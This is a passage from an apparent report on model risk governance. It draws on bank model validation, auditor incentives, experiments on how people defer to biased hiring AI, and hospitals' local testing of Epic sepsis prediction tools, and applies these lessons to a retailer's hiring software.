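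Federal regulators have also proposed new guidance for managing risks from outside suppliers, and in November they extended the public comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The outcome matters for generative AI because few banks build their own large language models.

### The Bank of England's expectations

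British regulators took a firmer approach. In May 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. It took effect a year later for UK banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models.

Under SS1/23's five principles, banks should identify their models and classify them by risk, govern them well, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and have measures ready to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. A bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. British law lets regulators take action against individual senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps in their area, so that manager has good reason to listen to a validator who raises concerns.

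| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | Bank of England, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion | Banks that use their own models to set capital |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Validators | Independent of development and use | Enough independence to be objective | Independent |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | The bank decides | Depends on the model's risk |
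| Named senior manager | No | No | Yes |

SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative outputs. A British bank that uses a language model to write credit assessments would therefore struggle to argue that the system is not a model. SS1/23 sets expectations rather than detailed legal requirements, but supervisors judge banks against them. It does not apply to smaller banks that use standard capital formulas, or to the retailer.

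### Stronger risk functions and lower losses

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that banks with stronger risk functions take fewer extreme losses. They studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Their index of risk function strength included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

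Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index had lower tail risk the following year. Those that scored high before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better results during it.

The index mostly measures standing, the "influence" part of effective challenge. The results suggest that a chief risk officer paid like an executive achieves more than one who reports to the traders' boss. But Ellul and Yerramilli could not assign strong risk functions to banks at random. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the appointment would partly reflect their caution. The researchers used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but no such method can remove it completely.

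The research on banks is at best indirect evidence for a firm like the retailer. It concerns bank losses, which shareholders want to avoid. Shareholders lose little when a hiring tool rejects good applicants, so a board has less reason to pay for a strong person to check it.

### When a low estimate pays

Other researchers have found that banks' own models understate risk, particularly where this saves the bank money. Since the 2000s, international rules have allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital against the loan.

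*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2016) studied German loans after this change. Banks moved their portfolios to the new method at different times, which allowed a comparison of loans under the two systems. The banks' default estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans under the model-based system defaulted more often but required less capital.

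The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so their lending staff seem to have known that the loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. The banks had the information, but either it did not reach the model that determined their capital, or nobody with authority wanted to correct the model.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Matthew Plosser and João Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same company on the same terms and each makes its own estimate of the chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower. Across a whole portfolio, estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point, which could improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third.

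This comparison can detect a bias before any borrower defaults. It does not show which bank is right, but honest errors should not correlate so closely with each bank's need for capital. A similar check might work for hiring tools. A regulator could run the same test applications through several vendors' products, or through one product as different employers have configured it, and look for employers whose settings produce unusually large gaps.

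Trading models follow the same pattern. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures with their trading losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest during stress across the financial system, when accurate figures matter most. Underreporting was also greater where the Basel penalties made it more profitable, which is hard to explain as accidental error.

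All these banks had risk staff and supervisors, and many had validators who could have run similar comparisons, but their models still understated risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the validators missed the problem, raised it and were overruled, or did not want to raise it. The studies are strong evidence that skill alone is not enough when managers benefit from a wrong answer.

The retailer's HR office has much less to read if the tool stays in use, which gives it a reason to report that the tool is fair, even though the retailer saves no capital by doing so. Ideally, the person who tests the tool should not depend on it.

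### What the European Central Bank found

Outside inspectors found faults that banks' own validators had left in place. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) investigated the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies from 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

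The corrections the ECB required raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure on which their capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12%. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had made these changes. Some of the 5,800 deficiencies were minor, and part of the increase came from the ECB enforcing a single interpretation of rules that banks had reasonably read differently. The total therefore does not measure how often validators made mistakes.

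Still, the banks had already approved these models internally, and earlier supervisors had approved them for setting capital. Finding the remaining problems took years of specialist inspections. No authority is likely to examine hiring software that closely, even at 65 employers.

The EU AI Act accepts banks' existing governance rules in place of its own monitoring duty. Those rules did not prevent the faults that the ECB found, and they mainly protect banks from losses rather than loan applicants from unfair decisions.

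### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how model validation can fail even at a bank with plenty of expertise. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Other traders nicknamed one of its London staff "the London Whale" because the trades were large enough to move the market. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

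In January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed VaR above its limit, and managers temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month the bank's model reviewers approved a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported VaR by about half and ended the breach without the office having to sell anything.

A JPMorgan management task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had concentrated on the new model's method and on test results supplied by the Chief Investment Office. They did not compare its figures with the old model's because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. If they had, someone would have had to explain why the portfolio looked half as risky under the new model.

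The model also ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10 = 20% instead of 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The task force thought this had probably halved the model's measure of volatility and so lowered VaR.

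Back-testing can expose an error of that size quickly. If daily results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a correct 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average. A forecast half that size lies at 1.16, and losses would exceed it on about 12% of days. The bank would expect about 31 exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and about five within the first 40 trading days, which is more than most accurate models produce in a year. Real trading results do not follow a normal distribution exactly, but the difference is large enough that a rough calculation is sufficient.

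The American guidance on effective challenge was nine months old when the reviewers approved the model. They worked from the traders' own tests, while managers were waiting for a model that would end the breach. Although the reviewers were formally separate from the traders and had the technical knowledge to find the error, they did not have enough time, data or determination to refuse approval.

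Other controls did give warnings. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's systems recorded these breaches, but managers mostly raised the limits, disputed the measurements or let the trades continue. In the detection chain, the bank knew about the model and received many warnings, but it failed to test the model properly or act on the warnings.

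Journalists reported on the trades in early April. On 10 May JPMorgan announced losses of about $2 billion and returned to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in September 2013.

The retailer could face a smaller version of the same problem when its vendor releases an update with a better bias report. Before switching, it could run the old and new versions on the same month's applications and ask the vendor to explain any large change. The retailer would need the vendor's cooperation, but not a statistician, to make this comparison, which JPMorgan's reviewers left out.

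### How well financial firms understand their AI

Many financial firms do not fully understand the AI they use, despite decades of work on models. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed banks, insurers and other firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI. When asked about the AI technologies they used, 34% reported a complete understanding and 46% a partial one.

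The two regulators attributed this largely to the use of other companies' models, which firms understood less well than systems they had built themselves. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. The results are two years old and self-reported. Firms may overstate their understanding to a regulator, and no firm can report on AI that its staff use without its knowledge.

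The survey also found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous. For the rest, firms relied on staff to step in when needed, which is hard to do well when the firm only partly understands the system.

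## Experiments: auditors and human reviewers

Researchers can test whether staff step in when a system is wrong by giving them output that contains known errors. They have tested outside auditors by repeating the auditors' measurements and comparing the results. New York City lawmakers rely on outside auditors for bias audits, and EU lawmakers rely on staff to oversee high-risk tools.

### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

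The strongest experiment on auditors was run at factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, took air and water readings, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

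Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000 to conduct. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new system with four parts:

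- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

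Repeating only a fifth of the readings can deter cheating. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented results at ten plants would have an 89% chance of at least one of them being revisited.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many auditors had reported values just below the limit, which made the plants look compliant without the readings being suspiciously low.

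| Readings between 75% and 100% of the particle limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this share by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

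Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%. When the researchers capped a few extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

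The reform fixed the testing step in the detection chain, and the threat of punishment then led plants to act. The researchers could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the new system received all of them. However, reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect.

### Could the same reform work for bias audits?

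Employers in New York choose and pay their own bias auditors, or rely on an audit the vendor bought, so these auditors have a similar reason to please the client. Copying the Gujarat reform would still be difficult.

New York City would first need to know whom to audit, and it has no list of employers that use covered tools. Gujarat's regulator had records of the state's industrial plants, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year. The reform did not significantly change that share.

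A repeat check also needs independent evidence. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, but a bias auditor usually works from records that the employer or vendor supplies. A second auditor given the same records would catch arithmetic errors but miss any applicants the company had left out. To find them, that auditor would have to take the records directly from the software or run test applications through it, much as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose for a random share of audits.

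Gujarat's plants also had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that could cut off their power. New York's law has no passing score and no known fines. An employer that honestly reported a low impact ratio could still be sued for discrimination, and that risk might take the place of the regulator's threat.

The retailer could adopt parts of the reform without waiting for the city. Internal audit, rather than HR, could choose the bias auditor, agree on a flat fee in advance, and pay a second statistician to repeat part of the work from the original records. This would cost more than a single audit, and the board would have to support it if HR objected.

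### The case against relying on reviewers

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that most of the evidence contradicted their central assumption that people can do this reliably.

The evidence he collected showed that people made mistakes both when they accepted an algorithm's output and when they overrode it. London police officers judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people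 trust wrong answers more.

Green's second, political objection was that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty tool seem acceptable and shift the blame to the front-line worker who uses it. He proposed that agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

His article also cites an exception, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his evidence came from courts, policing and general laboratory tasks, so it left open how recruiters would perform. The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

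### Professionals who knew about the bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row.

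The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that involved repaying money. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, which the "fair" AI left out. About a third of the professionals used each version, and the rest decided without AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

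The professionals followed both versions of the AI equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI, which strongly preferred men, reversed it. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because the professionals' own preferences influenced their decisions just as much with AI as without it.

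Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. But slight deference is enough to create a gap between groups. Suppose a recruiter compares 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman, and the tool always prefers the man. If she follows it 55% of the time, she picks 550 men and 450 women, an impact ratio of 0.82. Her records would show that she overrode the tool in 45% of cases, which an inspector might see as excellent oversight.

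The researchers had told these professionals about the problem, which completed the recognition step of the detection chain for them. The professionals also had full authority to ignore the advice, so the failure came when they had to act. The thirteen who later took part in interviews and workshops saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

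The payments may have encouraged professionals to defer to the AI. They earned a few euros, depending on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either version of the AI. The generic version also predicted performance better than the fair one, with an accuracy of about 91% against 85%. Working recruiters have a similar incentive if managers judge them by how their hires perform and nobody tracks whom they reject. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

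### A bias that single decisions hide

An American experiment found much stronger deference. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online, most of them not professional recruiters. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who did not choose the fifth had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

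The researchers controlled the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on preferences they had measured in three real language models and made the severe bias as extreme as possible. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and computer systems analyst, were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that the AI favoured white candidates | Chance that participants did |
|---|---|---|
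| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to prefer white candidates than without AI.

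Following the AI was not obviously foolish in any single case, because the four candidates were equally good and the recommendation served as a tie-breaker. The unfairness appeared only across many decisions. A recruiter who saw ten recommendations with the moderate bias would typically find seven that favoured white candidates. But an unbiased tool would produce seven or more about one time in six, so she would have little reason to suspect bias.

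This failure occurs at the recognition step. Somebody at the retailer would have to add up the results by group, because reading each file more carefully would not fix it.

Some participants probably did not try very hard. They received a fixed payment, and the researchers discarded 15% of the trials because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. The experiment also used only men's names, so it cannot show how people respond to bias by sex. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), senior author Aylin Caliskan explained that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain because they are sensitive, and that working in a laboratory gave the team careful control.

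### Recruiters who corrected part of the bias

A Danish job portal had real data, and its recruiters did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use or ignore the list, and could always search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

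The researchers compared the rate at which women in the database were chosen with the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' picks from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recommendations and own searches combined | 0.85 |

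Recruiters therefore removed some of the software's bias, and the two together came closest to equal treatment. The recruiters did not see candidates' names, photos or recorded gender. Unlike participants in either laboratory, they could easily find people the software had not recommended, and they looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy on average. The retailer's recruiters rarely open a file that scores below 60, so they have little chance to make the same correction.

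Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the comparison was not randomised and their choices may explain some of the difference. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Even with this help from recruiters, women remained less likely than men to hear about a vacancy. The company did not retrain the software during the 27 months, so recruiters had to make the same partial correction for each new vacancy. To measure the gap, the researchers had to infer gender from first names, because Jobindex had stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from considering it. New York's rules would not let a bias auditor infer gender this way.

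Overriding a tool can also make hiring worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the test results made worse hires on average. The study concerned the quality of hires and does not show that less human discretion is always better. The review concludes that a human reviewer is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

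### Training, warnings and rewards

No kind of help for reviewers has worked consistently. In the American experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use similar ones in bias training. After taking it, participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The effect was statistically significant overall but not in any of the follow-up comparisons between specific groups, so an employer should not expect much from a short test.

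A general warning did not help the Italian and German professionals, but a more specific one might. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed they were biased. The retailer could show its recruiters the tool's pass rates for men and women each month, which would reveal a pattern they cannot see in individual files. Researchers would still need to test whether recruiters then made better decisions or just overcorrected.

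Better software may make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given better AI. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Reviewers of an accurate tool find few errors, so they may stop looking.

Researchers have rarely tested rewards for reviewers. In Gujarat, extra pay for accuracy seems to have improved auditors' reports, but only alongside repeat checks that could measure accuracy. Neither laboratory experiment paid reviewers for catching biased advice. An employer could pay for this only if it knew which scores were wrong, and then it could correct them itself.

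The largest improvement in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came from changing the software. The fair AI removed the gender gap that the professionals showed without it. A deployer usually cannot make that change, but it can choose a vendor that has made it.

### Small stakes and planted errors

Laboratory results may exaggerate how much recruiters defer to AI. Participants did not have to work with the person they chose or explain the choice to a manager. The American participants had no reason beyond the AI's advice to prefer one qualified candidate to another, while real applicants usually differ. The researchers also planted more extreme bias than most vendors would be willing to sell. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in the retailer's HR office.

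Other differences work in the opposite direction. Participants made four or 12 choices, rather than hundreds under a deadline, and knew that researchers were studying them. The professionals in Italy and Germany received an explicit warning that a vendor is unlikely to display. Short experiments also miss what people learn over time. At Jobindex, the ratio rose over the 27 months for vacancies where recruiters used the recommendations, possibly because they learned the software's weaknesses.

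An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing its own reviewers during normal work. The retailer could take 20 old applications from people it hired who did well, with their permission change the names, and put the applications among the new files with scores in the 50s. If recruiters advanced only four, their true rate of catching such applicants would probably be between about 8% and 42%. The compliance manager could then conclude that human oversight was missing most strong applicants with wrongly low scores. Green wanted agencies to produce this kind of evidence before adopting a tool.

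## Local validation: hospitals that test purchased prediction tools

Many American hospitals buy software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and some check its predictions against their own patients' records, which researchers call local validation. Most hospitals get these tools from the company that supplies their patient record system, so they are deployers much as the retailer is. But they find out what happened to their patients, and the larger ones employ statisticians.

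### Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of hospital record systems, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC measures discrimination, the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

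Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the tool's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of only 0.63. These are the results when a score of 6 or more triggered an alert:

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
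|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The tool flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. This was better than chance, since flagging 18% of stays at random would have missed about 82%, but it gave doctors and nurses little help. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and only 183, or about one flagged stay in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

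### Why the vendor's figure was higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool could therefore get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

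A hiring vendor could make its tool look accurate in the same way. If the vendor counts every applicant whom recruiters hired as a success, and the recruiters had seen the scores, the measured accuracy partly reflects the scores' influence on the recruiters. The retailer's compliance manager could ask the vendor how it defined success and whether the people who judged it had seen the scores.

Outside researchers have also tested Epic's other tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients.

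| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was accurate for the deterioration tool but much too high for three of the others. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures alone which ones were accurate.

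Test results from one hospital may not hold at another either. Across nine hospitals in one study, the first sepsis tool's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The tool did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. It released the model in 2022. Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). It now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it with patients, according to internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

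Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version performed much better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with the outside results.

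False alarms remained common. When each health system set its alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The retailer has the same problem if it adopts a cut-off of 60 because other employers use it.

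The four health systems were already using the new model when they tested it. Its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis, so this effect was probably small. They could not count patients with untreated sepsis.

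Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested a sepsis prediction model silently before anyone relied on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then had it score 198,494 new ones without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis staff used. From this test, the hospital group learned roughly how well the model worked and how many false alarms to expect.

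Even a careful test can produce a misleading figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of a new sepsis model at three other Massachusetts hospitals, without training on local data. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised about six false alerts for every true one. Judged repeatedly through each stay, as a nurse would experience it, its AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to about 24 for every true one. Both calculations were correct, but a manager who saw only the first would have expected far fewer interruptions on the wards.

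### Slow to switch

All four health systems in the 2026 study used the old model for alerts until they installed the new one. Michigan installed it around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the old model's failings, so finding and publishing the problem did not quickly lead to action. The hospital may have considered a weak warning better than none until it could install a replacement.

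Other hospitals were also slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, Epic said 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original. Hospitals that follow Epic's advice must gather their own data and train the new model before they switch, which takes staff time that some may not have.

### How many hospitals test their tools

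Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). They found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from their record system's vendor. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group, or built their own models.

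In the University of Minnesota's summary, Nong warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. Rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas were among the least likely to test their predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias, study finds*. Their patients may also differ most from those in the vendor's data.

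The federal government's health technology office (ONC) published results from the 2024 round in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (ONC, 2025). By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The table shows the share of those hospitals that had tested all or most of their models on their own data.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
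|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Customers of the largest record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% |

Overall, testing for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and testing for bias rose from 44%. The independent hospitals, which most resemble the retailer, did not improve. The gap in accuracy testing between them and hospitals in groups grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Customers of the largest vendor may test more because it gives them better testing tools, or because they are bigger and richer.

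These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test carefully. Only 51% of hospitals responded, usually through their head of IT, and a hospital could count a quick check as an evaluation. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested any models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. If the person expected to know most about a hospital's software cannot answer, probably few other staff know the results of any test.

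Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one committee, department or executive was responsible for evaluating predictive AI. The survey does not show whether these groups check the tools independently or each assume that another has done the work.

Other research also finds large differences between hospitals. In a 2025 survey of finance chiefs, 70% said their health system had some process for governing AI, but only 18% reported a mature AI programme, and those were mostly large organisations (Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not, survey finds*). *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at teaching hospitals, where practices ranged from well-defined procedures to arrangements that depended on personal relationships. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment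 and integration in hospitals* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI governance in American hospitals as fragmented and reactive.

### What the retailer lacks

The retailer gets 30,000 applications a year, almost as many cases as the first Michigan study had, but it lacks most of the other things that made that study possible.

| What made the test possible | Michigan | The retailer |
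|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Staff can see whether a low-scoring patient develops sepsis | Nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed |
| Data | The hospital held the scores and the medical records | The vendor may hold the scores |
| Staff | Doctors and statisticians who do research | No statistician |
| Freedom to publish | Researchers build careers on publishing | A published gap could help applicants sue |

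Local validation depends most on knowing outcomes. A patient with a low score stays in hospital, so the hospital eventually learns of the tool's mistakes, whereas employers and banks learn little about the people they turn down.

Testing a tool can take little work when the tester has access to its scores. For a second study of the old sepsis tool, covering 77,000 patients, the Michigan researchers only had to retrieve scores that the hospital had already stored, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The retailer could get the same access through a contract requiring the vendor to hand over every score each month.

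Michigan published its work, so other hospitals could learn from it. An employer that finds a fault in a hiring tool has good reason to tell only the vendor, so the vendor's other customers may never hear of it.

The retailer could still copy the silent test. For two months, recruiters would read all 5,000 applications without seeing the scores and hire about 250 people. This would require as much extra reading as suspending the tool. A year later, shop managers who had never seen the scores would rate the new staff. Suppose half of the hires had scored below 60, and 80% of the high scorers but only 65% of the low scorers had done well. A standard statistical test would detect that difference about three times in four. If the low scorers did as well as the high scorers, the retailer would have good reason to doubt its cut-off. The test would provide no outcomes for applicants the recruiters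 rejected, but it would provide them for some people the tool would have screened out.

### Vendor reporting and shared tests

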